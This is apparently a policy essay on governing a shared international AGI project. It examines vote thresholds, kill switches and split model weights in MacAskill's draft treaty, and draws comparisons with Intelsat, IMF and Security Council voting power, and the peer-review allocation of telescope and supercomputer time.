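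Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds the system, limiting the values it may have, deploying a model, releasing model weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty.

Companies and individuals may hold equity but may not vote, which could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and their equity were excluded from the count, the total would fall to 77 and the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could then make every major decision alone, and could even amend the treaty to remove the other members' remaining protections. If all the equity carried votes, the two-thirds rule would constrain the United States,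 because it would need another 14.7 points and the eight other founders together have 15.

This could be the case from the first day. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, so nobody would hold that equity at the start. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing might not carry votes either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

| Who holds the 23 per cent | Does the reserved 10 per cent vote? | Votes counted | American share |
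|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies and individuals, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies and individuals, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% |

If the reserved equity carries votes, companies and individuals would have to buy 22 of the 23 points to bring the United States to two thirds of the vote. If it doesn't, 12 points would be enough.

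The treaty could instead require two thirds of all equity, including equity without voting rights. In the last case in the table, the United States and the other founders would then need 66.7 of the 67 votes that exist, so any founder with more than a third of a point, possibly including New Zealand, could block a major decision. If only voting equity counted, the United States could make major decisions alone. The draft refers to "vote share", which fits counting only voting equity better, but the treaty would need to specify which count applies.

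MacAskill's summary of the plan adds a safeguard that at least two thirds of the founding members must also agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need five others, including at least one from outside the Five Eyes. A voting share of 67.5 per cent would not be enough. But the draft treaty at the end of the same document omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. MacAskill warns that many of his specifics are probably wrong, so the omission may be an oversight, but it is serious because the condition is the main formal check on the United States. Intelsat's old rule, which required a margin of 12.5 points, would also close the gap. With 77 votes in the count, the United States would have to win at least half of the other 25.

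Neither list of major decisions includes how to allocate queries. The decision on when to deploy a model might cover public access, but a government could question the system long before deployment. On the natural reading, the United States could use its ordinary majority to give itself most of the computing time or put its own questions first. In this respect, MacAskill's plan resembles the Intelsat of 1964 rather than that of 1973.

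### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill proposes safeguards in addition to votes because he worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be on American territory and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for all of them. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

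Cryptographers can do something similar with a key, dividing it among nine holders so that any six can reconstruct it but any five learn nothing about it. Encrypting the weights with such a key would protect them in storage. But a computer has to use the weights to answer questions, and the operators of an ordinary data centre could copy them once the founders had unlocked them. A single legitimate vote to start the system could therefore give its host a permanent copy. To prevent this, the founders would need hardware that keeps the weights secret from the people who run the machines.

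The plan leaves open whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, any of the nine could shut down a system the others had come to depend on. If several had to act together, the United States could prevent a shutdown by persuading or intimidating just enough of them. American soldiers could also reach a switch inside an American data centre, and the switch would not disable a copy of the weights that somebody had already moved elsewhere.

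In his annotated copy of the proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept the switches. He suggests a milder alternative in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips. Ownership would give the allies a legal claim, but the claim would be hard to enforce against a government that had taken possession of the chips.

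### The case for a dominant member

MacAskill gives the United States a majority mainly because he doubts that it would join on other terms. The country already leads in AI, and he expects it to dominate the technology if no international project exists. A majority would also allow quick decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

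In return, the United States would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. He admits such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed another country was about to gain power over them.

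MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, offer another argument for a coalition. They think the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it would in effect be a world government. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to turn the project into an autocracy. If n such leaders would have to conspire to do it, and their characters are independent, the chance that they all want to is 0.2^n, which is 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

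But n is the number of leaders whose cooperation is necessary, not the number of members. For decisions that the United States can make alone by simple majority, n is one and the chance is still 20 per cent. If the treaty required six founders' consent for major decisions, and the leaders were independent, the chance for those decisions would fall to about 0.006 per cent. Allied leaders often depend on Washington for their defence, so the true figure would be higher.

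MacAskill and Hadshar also defend unequal, fixed votes. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes followed population, a country might use advanced technology to multiply its citizens and take over. They acknowledge that fixed votes could become very disproportionate as populations changed.

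MacAskill calls the small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to share control. He and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people means 100 million times as many people are represented, while extending it from hundreds of millions to everyone adds only about another factor of ten. This comparison shows the danger of a single ruler, but it gives the billions left out little reason to accept the arrangement. Their governments would be subject to decisions made by nine others and might have strong reasons to steal the weights or build a rival system.

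Each added member would make leaks more likely. Intelsat gave its members free use of the inventions made under its contracts, which an AGI project could not safely do. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. That would help with security, but later members would have to rely on the founders' account of what the system could do.

MacAskill lists bureaucracy as another drawback, since it could let competitors catch up or lead to mistakes that end with people losing control of AI. He proposes letting the United States make most decisions, which would speed up the project but also make it less international. He has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI software will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Forethought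 does not currently plan to continue the work.

### Satellites and answers

Like a shared oracle, Intelsat was expensive and had a limited capacity that members had to divide, and one country could have built it alone. It also had strategic value, which pushed the United States towards cooperation. Forethought argues that AGI might make cooperation even more attractive, because the United States depends on allies for chips as it never did for satellites. It adds that when the benefits are enormous, even a small share is worth having. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken once the oracle is running. A country that already has enough chips can ignore a threat to cut off supplies, and larger benefits also increase the reward for seizing everything.

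A communications network becomes more useful as more people join it, and the United States could not have had its global system without foreign ground stations. By contrast, a government can read an oracle's answer alone, and may value it most when nobody else has seen it. Satellites carried messages that their users had written, so a member with too few circuits suffered delay and expense, whereas a member with too few questions for an oracle might never learn what its partners had discovered.

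Armed forces could build their own satellite systems and leave the commercial one to civilians. The military and civilian uses of a general adviser would be much harder to separate, because the same model could help design a vaccine, plan a military campaign or find a weakness in another state's computers. Forethought accepts that military value makes a joint project harder, and therefore proposes keeping the membership small.

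America's allies could accept a poor bargain on Intelsat in 1964 because they correctly expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The most worrying difference is that five years with a superintelligent adviser could leave the United States far stronger than when it signed. Forethought recognizes that if American dominance grew, the United States would be less willing to give up future influence in exchange for present control. The 1964 treaty remained in force until a permanent one replaced it. If MacAskill's treaty did the same, a member that was gaining power would benefit from every year of delay.

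## The IMF and the UN Security Council: the influence of the strongest members

The United States began with a majority of the votes at Intelsat. But it holds about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and one vote in fifteen on the UN Security Council. It can veto important decisions in both bodies. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how far its influence goes beyond these formal rights.

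### The American veto at the IMF

The IMF has 191 members. Each appoints a governor, and the Board of Governors leaves most business to a smaller Executive Board. Votes depend mainly on quotas, the sums that countries subscribe, which roughly follow the size of their economies. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the most important need 85 per cent of the votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, puts the American share at 16.49 per cent. The other 190 members together hold only 83.51 per cent, so the United States can block the most important decisions alone, which no other country can do.

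The members have raised the threshold to protect this veto. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) recounts that the founders planned an 80 per cent threshold when the United States had 33 per cent of the votes. In 1969 the members raised it to 85 per cent so that the United States could contribute a smaller share and still block decisions. Changing the quotas also takes 85 per cent, so the United States can block a redistribution of votes. China has the world's second-largest economy but slightly fewer votes than Japan.

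Leech calculated Banzhaf indices, which count how often a member's vote decides the outcome, for the IMF's 178 members in 1999. Petróczy has repeated the calculation with recent figures.

| Member and date | Share of votes | Banzhaf share at 50% | Banzhaf share at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999 | 17.55% | 25.40% | 3.57% |
| United States, 2025 | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% |
| Japan, 1999 | 6.30% | 5.55% | 3.57% |
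| Japan, 2025 | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.91% |

Under a simple majority, the United States has a considerably larger share of the power than of the votes. When an 85 per cent majority is required, its power index falls to the same level as Japan's, because a proposal needs nearly everyone's support and so almost any large member can be critical. But the United States can block a proposal alone, while Japan needs allies with almost nine percentage points of the vote, such as China and Italy together.

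Leech separated these kinds of power using two measures devised by the sociologist James Coleman. The power to prevent action is the proportion of successful votes that a member could have defeated by changing sides. The power to initiate action is the proportion of failed votes that it could have rescued by changing sides. With a simple majority, both were 76 per cent for the United States. With an 85 per cent majority, its power to prevent action rose to 100 per cent, but its power to initiate action fell to about one in 80,000. Only about one in 80,000 of all possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

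In 1943 John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation when the IMF was being designed, warned the Americans that a high voting threshold would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. Leech agreed and advised the United States to support simple majorities. That advice suits a country that wants the institution to do new things, but a country that likes the existing rules may prefer the veto. A government whose engineers ran a shared oracle could well be in that position.

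Petróczy finds that power would match votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 60 per cent, depending on how one measures the fit. At 58 per cent, the United States would have 16.94 per cent of the power, but only about a quarter of the possible combinations of votes would pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority.

These calculations describe the rules but not what countries want. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that an index that ignores preferences explains nothing about actual decisions. The IMF's practice gives them some support, because its directors avoid formal votes and prefer consensus. Leech replied that the indices are a tool for designing institutions, and that members bargain with the voting strengths in mind even without a formal vote. Both points can be true, but the calculations cannot show how often a large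 member gets its way in the bargaining.

### Five vetoes and ten temporary seats

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) and ten elected ones, who serve for two years. A substantive resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Britain and France have cast none since 1990, although they have the same right of veto as the other three.

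The count leaves out drafts that governments never put to a vote because they expected a veto. It also excludes two vetoes from private meetings, since the official records do not name the countries that cast them.

Since 2022 every veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly (Global Issues, *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use*, 2024), but this publicity has not made vetoes rare. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organization that follows the Council's work. In 2025 the United States twice vetoed drafts on the Middle East that all 14 other members supported (SCProcedure, *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments*, 2025). The debates may have prevented some vetoes, but a government that cares enough about an issue will evidently accept the embarrassment.

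The elected members have very little formal power. The Shapley-Shubik index measures voting power by taking every possible order in which members could join a coalition one at a time and counting how often each member casts the deciding vote. By this measure, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the power and each elected member has less than 0.2 per cent, so paying for an elected member's vote would seem pointless.

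### What a temporary seat is worth

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested whether anyone does. They used data on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. They compared each country's aid while it sat on the Council with its aid in other years, so a country that always receives a lot of aid would not distort the comparison. They also allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends.

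American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent during its term on the Council, though this only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. UN aid rose by 8 per cent, which could easily be chance. The researchers then sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the third of years with the fewest articles, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the third with the most, they got nearly 170 per cent more, and UN aid rose by 53 per cent. A typical developing country received about $45 million extra from the United States in one of those high-coverage years.

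The percentages should be read with caution because Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms and entered years without American aid as $1, so going from no aid to a modest grant counted as an enormous proportional rise. When they left those years out, the increase in busy years shrank to about 40 per cent. It was still statistically significant, but in the same analysis members received about 40 per cent less than usual in quiet years, which the vote-buying theory does not predict.

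The extra aid might have an innocent explanation, such as a seat drawing attention to a poor country's needs, or a country becoming better at diplomacy and so winning both elections and aid. Neither explanation fits the timing very well, because aid did not rise until the election year and returned to about its old level after the country left the council. Countries also start campaigning for a seat years in advance, before they can know whether a crisis will make their votes valuable. This is fairly good evidence that the seat itself brings in money, but it cannot show that the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it.

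Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, looked for the same effect in IMF lending, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary Council members took part in IMF programmes 34 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other countries. With permanent differences between countries taken into account, the gap was 4.2 percentage points. It appeared only among poor and middle-income countries.

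IMF loans usually come with conditions, such as cutting a budget deficit. In 206 agreements from 1997 to 2003, Council members faced an average of 17 conditions, while other countries faced 21. Dreher and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the agreements covered only 38 countries, few of which had served on the Council. They found that Council membership had no effect on the size of loans.

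Their study strengthens the earlier one in some respects. Elections to the Council depend heavily on countries in a region taking turns. They do this most evenly in Africa, and the pattern held there too, which makes it less likely that some hidden change in a country explains both its seat and its loans. But the effect on lending was no larger in newsworthy years, so the most striking part of Kuziemko and Werker's evidence did not carry over to the IMF. Another check for hidden causes gave a weaker result, which lost statistical significance when the researchers included all their control variables.

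In a separate paper, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that temporary Security Council members also received more World Bank projects. Daniel Lim and James Vreeland (2013), in *Regional Organizations and International Politics*, examined the Asian Development Bank, where Japan is especially influential. In data on 24 developing countries from 1968 to 2009, Council membership raised the bank's loans by more than 30 per cent on average. The effect was strongest after 1985, when Japan began to assert itself more in the bank. Both papers share the weakness of comparing members with non-members instead of observing a trade.

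A newer study, *Buying Votes and International Organizations* by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, comes closer to observing vote buying because it uses records of how countries voted in the Security Council up to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more aid directly from it. Countries less close to Washington that did the same received loans from international lenders, and countries that voted against the United States received neither. The researchers think governments use international bodies to hide favours that voters at home would dislike. However, some countries might have voted the same way without persuasion and been rewarded afterwards.

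Bought votes rarely decide the outcome, but Dreher and colleagues suggest they are still worth paying for because a large majority makes an action look legitimate. They cite research in which the Council's support for a military action raised an American president's approval rating by as much as nine points. The strongest member of an oracle consortium might likewise pay smaller members to endorse a decision it could have made without them, and an outsider could mistake their agreement for evidence of joint control.

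### Rules for ordinary cases

The political scientist Randall Stone proposed a general explanation in *Controlling Institutions* (2011). Weak states can refuse to join an international body, and the strongest state wants them in it, so the strongest state accepts formal rules that give them more say than they could win by pressure alone. In ordinary cases everyone follows the rules. When the strongest state has a vital interest at stake, it gets its way informally, and the others tolerate this because they would still rather have the body than not. But if exceptions become too common, the body loses its legitimacy and members begin to leave.

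IMF lending fits this account reasonably well. High debt payments, low investment and low income all make a loan more likely, which is consistent with a lender that follows economic rules. Politics changes the outcome at the margin. Dreher and colleagues quote a declassified American document's conclusion that the United States had never suffered a major defeat on a major issue in the organizations surveyed when it used the resources it had for influence. Officials may overstate their success in such reports, but the document describes almost exactly the selective control in Stone's theory.

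Whether a weaker member should stay depends on how often the strongest member overrides the rules and how much the weaker member would lose by leaving. Suppose a weaker member gains 1 from each decision made under the rules and loses 9 from each exception. If the strongest member overrides a fraction p of decisions, the weaker member's average gain is (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p. If it would lose nothing by leaving, it should leave once p passes 10 per cent. If it would lose 4, it should stay until p reaches 50 per cent. A treaty that outlaws every rival laboratory, as MAGIC would, increases the loss from leaving and so lets the strongest member break the rules more often.

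The IMF handles many loans in which the United States has little interest, and a shared oracle would likewise receive routine questions, perhaps about crop diseases or the strength of a bridge. But members would most want to control questions about weapons, codes, the weaknesses of other governments and the design of a better oracle, and the strongest member would have a vital interest in all of these. On Stone's theory, the weaker members would keep their rights only over routine questions.

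The other members might still think the arrangement worthwhile, since a routine answer could be a cure for malaria. That would give them a reason to stay, but it would not restrain the strongest member. An exception would also be easier to hide than at the IMF, where members can at least see who has received a loan. A government that hosted the oracle could secretly put its own question first.

### The resolution on Iraq

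In early 2003 the United States and Britain asked the Security Council to authorize an invasion of Iraq. With Spain and Bulgaria they had four of the nine votes they needed. The undecided members were Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, several of them poor countries like those in the aid studies. Kuziemko and Werker cite a press report that the United States promised temporary members rich rewards for their support. The sponsors still could not get nine votes, France said it would use its veto, and the draft resolution never came to a vote.

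This is important evidence against the idea that the United States can simply buy the Council's votes. It failed on the issue it cared about most, with inducements to offer and heavy press attention. Public opinion in many of the undecided countries opposed the war, which made it politically riskier for their governments to vote in favor. The permanent members also disagreed, so a small state that refused Washington had powerful states on its side.

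A country that votes against the strongest member can lose aid. When Yemen opposed the use of force against Iraq in a 1990 vote, the United States cut off all $70 million of its aid to the country. Yemen then went six years without an IMF programme, although a civil war in 1994 may be part of the reason. Cuba also opposed the United States over Iraq in those years, but Dreher and colleagues point out that it had left the IMF in 1964 and so had no IMF loans to lose. If a member of an oracle consortium depended on the strongest member for chips, loans or defence, its position would be closer to Yemen's than to Cuba's.

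The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 without the resolution they had sought, because the Council had no way to stop the American army. A body that ran its own oracle could do more, since it could deny an answer to a member that lost a vote. But it would need physical control of the machine, because a member with a copy of the model weights could get the answer despite losing the vote.

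### Inspectors and staff who disagreed

Before the invasion, the staff of another international body contradicted the American case for war. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He reported that documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors also doubted the American claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. After the war, American investigators found no revived programme.

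The IAEA could disagree because it had its own evidence. Its inspectors had visited the sites, and its experts could examine the documents and assess the tubes without relying on American analysts. ElBaradei also presented the findings in public. The staff of a body controlling an oracle would likewise need to be able to read the oracle's logs and reproduce its answers without the host government's permission.

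Two later decisions about senior officials suggest that such independence is fragile but can survive. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, who ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his post back. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found little support, and the IAEA's board reappointed him.

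Funding doesn't obviously explain the different results, since the United States paid roughly a fifth to a quarter of each organization's regular budget. ElBaradei had an advantage because his most controversial findings were already public and had turned out to be right. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a controlling body should make its technical chief difficult to dismiss before any dispute begins, perhaps with a single long term and a high threshold for removal.

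Evidence on whether the IMF's staff act independently is mixed. The size of loans did not change for Council members, which Dreher and colleagues regard as a possible sign that the staff's economic guidelines bind even the IMF's largest members. Oil-rich Trinidad and Tobago received no loan while it sat on the Council. But the staff are also responsible for the number of conditions, which fell for Council members. Either the staff anticipated what the largest members wanted, or those members intervened. An oracle's technicians could also anticipate a powerful government's wishes without being instructed, for instance by moving its question up the queue.

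The staff seem to have more freedom to act when the largest members disagree. Dreher and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Mark Copelovitch suggesting that the IMF is a less effective tool for its main shareholders when they are divided. Smaller members could create such a division by voting together. Petróczy describes research by Dennis and Robert Leech, who calculated that a single European vote at the IMF would reduce American power and increase that of smaller countries. Germany, France, Britain and Italy already hold 16.39 per cent of the votes, so together they could veto any decision that needs 85 per cent.

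The UN aid figures give some support to diversified funding. Kuziemko and Werker divided UN aid by agency and found the clearest effect at UNICEF, the children's fund, whose directors have all been American. In busy years, UNICEF's aid to Council members rose by 63 per cent. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant at the UN Development Programme, where the United States supplied a smaller share of the money. They found no apparent pattern at the World Food Programme or the refugee agency. These results are consistent with the idea that influence depends on funding and appointments, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the Development Programme differed from UNICEF. Donors may also earmark their contributions to UNICEF for particular projects, so some of the extra aid could have been American money that the United States was entitled to direct.

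Publishing records would make favours easier to detect. The IMF kept most of its agreements secret until the late 1990s, so the evidence on conditions covers few countries. An oracle's controlling body could keep each question confidential but publish who asked it, when, how much computing time it took and whether anyone moved it up the queue. Researchers could then check whether a small member received more computing time when its vote was needed.

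Anyone checking a consortium for favouritism would have far less data than researchers have had on aid. Kuziemko and Werker needed 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year, to find an effect of Security Council membership on American aid that was barely significant on average. A consortium of nine countries would produce 45 such observations in five years. Statistics would be unlikely to reveal favouritism in time, so the consortium would need inspectors with the authority to examine individual decisions, including secret ones.

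## Telescopes and supercomputers: how committees ration a shared machine

Astronomers have shared expensive machines for decades, and far more of them want time on the best telescopes than can have it. The committees that decide whose questions about the sky come first are the closest existing model for allocating queries to a superintelligent question-answerer. They also publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to study who benefits and how often reviewers agree.

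### From proposal to observation

Most large observatories follow a similar procedure, which *How to access astronomical observation facilities* (2026) outlines. Staff check that each application is valid, then a committee and sometimes outside reviewers assess it. The committee ranks all the applications and awards telescope time from the top of the list until no time is left.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore uses committees to allocate observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope every year. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes the round for observations starting in July 2026.

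1. STScI published its call on 1 August 2025 and closed it on 15 October. Astronomers sent 2,930 proposals, and the institute disqualified 75 for breaking rules on length, format, policy or anonymity.
2. The institute matched proposals to reviewers by expertise, conflicts of interest and workload. A group of 322 external reviewers graded most requests for up to 20 hours without meeting. Eighteen panels graded most of the larger ones, discussed the best third and graded those again. Two executive committees handled requests for more than 130 hours.
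3. Each panel had an initial budget of hours and ranked its best proposals down to twice that budget.
4. The institute's director, who formally makes the selection, received the recommendations on 5 March 2026. Applicants heard the result eight days later.
5. Staff then checked whether the winning observations were technically sound and whether they repeated earlier ones, before putting them on the schedule.

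Applicants asked for 99,782 hours and received 8,009. In the next round they asked for 138,460 hours when 7,700 were on offer, a ratio of 18 to 1, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. The older Hubble telescope is less oversubscribed. Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, counted requests for 20,487 orbits of observing time, about 7.5 times as many as STScI expected to award.

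Copying the way the Webb procedure set its panels' initial budgets would be risky. Each panel's budget was proportional to the hours its applicants had requested, so a field could increase its share by asking for more. Astronomers in one field rarely coordinate to do this, but a government could tell all its ministries to double their requests.

Observatories also keep some time outside the yearly round. STScI's *JWST Opportunities and Policies* invites requests for the director's discretionary time all year. Applicants in the ordinary round can win the right to interrupt the schedule if a specified kind of event occurs, such as a star exploding. The fastest of these interruptions take two days or less, according to NRAO's *Continuing Opportunity*.

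### National shares at ALMA

ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, combines merit ranking with fixed shares for the regions that pay for it and for Chile, its host. The Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) give the hours on its main array.

| Region | Share | Hours offered | Hours requested for each hour offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33.75% | 1,451 | 10.2 |
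| North America | 33.75% | 1,451 | 7.7 |
| East Asia | 22.5% | 968 | 8.1 |
| Chile | 10% | 430 | 5.2 |

Reviewers rank all the proposals together, and the observatory follows the ranking while keeping to each region's share of observing time. European astronomers therefore face about twice as much competition as Chilean ones, and a European proposal may lose to a lower-ranked one from Chile. All the regions give up some time for applicants from the rest of the world.

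ALMA also keeps up to 5 per cent of its time in reserve, and its director decides how to use it. According to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Director’s Discretionary Time Proposals* (2025), a committee of eight advises the director, with two members each from Europe, North America and East Asia, and one each from Chile and the observatory. The members of an oracle consortium would have to watch their own director closely, because the director could answer one government's question while the others waited for the next round.

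Until 2019, panels of senior astronomers reviewed proposals for time on the ALMA telescope, about 100 for each panellist. The observatory has since switched to having applicants review one another's proposals, a system proposed in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009). Each team names a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from other teams without discussing them. If the reviewer doesn't finish, the observatory rejects the team's own proposal.

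This spreads the work over about 1,100 people, but each has a reason to mark down a competitor. A controlling body could reward reviewers whose rankings match the group's. That would discourage sabotage, but it would also punish an expert who noticed a danger the others missed.

### How often reviewers agree

Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed more than 20,000 proposals. Under the new system, 26 per cent of them received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. Two reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals put them in the same order only 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Members of the old panels agreed no more often before they met. After discussion, they agreed 63 to 71 per cent of the time, either because they heard good arguments or because they deferred to a confident colleague.

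Even when the members of one panel agree, another panel might not agree with them. Carpenter and Corvillón cite an experiment, reported in 1981 by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, in which new reviewers judged 150 applications to the US National Science Foundation. In a large proportion of cases, an application's success depended on who happened to review it.

Averaging many opinions can still give a useful ranking. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is really better and that each reviewer independently recognizes it with probability q. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 56.5 per cent of the time, q is about 68 per cent. Ten such reviewers, voting on the same pair and tossing a coin to break ties, would choose the better proposal about 87 per cent of the time.

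The calculation assumes that a right order exists, which Merrifield and Saari deny, and that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If seven of the ten worked for governments that wanted the same question refused, adding more reviewers like them would make the wrong result more certain.

ALMA's figures show little sign of regional favouritism. Proposals from Europe and North America ranked above average under both systems, and those from Chile and East Asia below, although East Asia's have improved since 2022. Europeans make up more of the new reviewers than of the old panels, which the observatory balanced by regional share, but European proposals did not rank any better. The observatory began hiding applicants' names at about the same time, though, which could have offset any favouritism. Astronomers also have less reason to favour their own country than government officials would.

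### Hiding the applicant's name

In dual-anonymous review, applicants don't know who their reviewers are and reviewers don't know whose proposal they are reading. Hubble adopted it in 2018 after years in which men had done better than women. The University of Colorado Boulder (2020) reported that across 15,545 applications, 3,533 of them led by women, the success rate was 23 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women. Strolger recounts in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* that the bias appeared only when panels met. Two researchers, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, noticed that much of the discussion was about applicants' track records instead of the proposed science.

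In the first anonymous round, women succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time and men 8.0 per cent, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020). A gap that small in one round could be chance. STScI had removed names from proposals in stages, and *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) compared five rounds after the changes began with 11 before. It found that women's proposals were significantly more likely to succeed afterwards. Male reviewers had rated women's proposals significantly worse than men's in the last round before the changes, but there was no such difference in three of the later rounds.

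XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, has had a gap similar to Hubble's. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) examined 20 rounds, in which men succeeded 41.5 per cent of the time and women 37.7 per cent. Men did better in 14 of the rounds and women in five. Men's greater experience explained only about one percentage point of the gap.

Anonymity also seems to reduce the advantage of established applicants. At ALMA, astronomers who had applied in every round ranked above average under the panels, but lost much of this advantage after the observatory began to hide names. The body controlling an oracle could also hide names to stop reviewers from favouring famous institutes, provided that the text of a question did not reveal who was asking.

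### Supercomputers

Supercomputers resemble an oracle more closely than telescopes do, because their owners divide computing time and the same machine can serve many purposes. The US Department of Energy awards about 60 per cent of the time on its largest open-science machines through its INCITE programme, which is open to researchers from any country. Scientists judge the importance of each project, and the laboratories' staff judge whether its software can use so large a machine well.

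Most of the remaining time goes to a second programme and to reserves that the laboratory directors control. The second programme favours the department's own priorities and can respond to national emergencies. The department thus lets applicants worldwide compete for more than half of the time on these machines and keeps considerable control over the rest. It runs secret nuclear-weapons calculations mainly on separate computers.

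EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, splits the time on each machine between the EU and the countries that host it. The EU's share depends on how much it paid and cannot exceed half. EuroHPC awards that share through open calls, with expert review for large requests and quicker decisions for small ones. It can also grant time directly to strategic European projects or in an emergency. The host countries allocate the rest under their own rules.

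In March 2020, American laboratories, universities and companies pooled computers for research on COVID-19 and reviewed proposals as they arrived. They could act quickly because they had agreed on the purpose beforehand. Rival states could make a similar agreement about epidemics or earthquakes, but probably not about wars.

### Dividing 1,000 hours

Suppose A, B and C own an oracle with 1,000 hours to award, and contributed 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its cost. Each proposal is for a 20-hour series of questions, so 50 can succeed. Reviewers find 100 proposals good enough to run: 64 from A, 26 from B and 10 from C. A has more experts, so it wrote 38 of the best 50, while B wrote 10 and C wrote 2.

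Under fixed shares, the reviewers choose each member's best proposals until that member's hours run out. Under merit ranking, they choose the best 50 proposals, regardless of which members submitted them. In a lottery, each of the 100 proposals has an even chance of being chosen.

| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | Hours for C | Proposals from the best 50 that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 500 | 300 | 200 | 37 |
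| Merit ranking | 760 | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| Lottery (average) | 640 | 260 | 100 | 25 |
| Merit, with at least 100 hours each | 700 | 200 | 100 | 47 |

C gains most from fixed shares, because all ten of its proposals succeed, including eight that would have failed on merit. A gains most from merit ranking. This is a realistic advantage, since researchers in the United States led 618 of the 884 proposals in Hubble's latest round. The lottery suits C better than merit ranking does, but C could not plan around it, because C would get between 80 and 120 hours only about two-thirds of the time.

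The last row adds a guaranteed minimum to merit ranking. C gets 100 hours, and only three of the best 50 proposals lose their places (all three are assumed to be A's). Europe and Canada, NASA's partners on the Webb telescope, have guarantees of this kind. In the 2026 round, European-led proposals won 26.5 per cent of the hours and Canadian-led ones 5.6 per cent.

Members could manipulate any of these rules. Under fixed shares, A might press C to use its hours for A's questions, perhaps in return for a loan or military protection. The published accounts would still record 200 hours for C. Members would also fight hardest over the shares when they wrote the charter, and would have trouble changing them later.

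Under merit ranking, a member could influence who reviews proposals and what counts as merit. A country with large laboratories would do better if proposals were judged on "scientific importance" than on "benefit to the poorest". A member could also hire professional proposal writers or use its own AI models to make its applications more persuasive.

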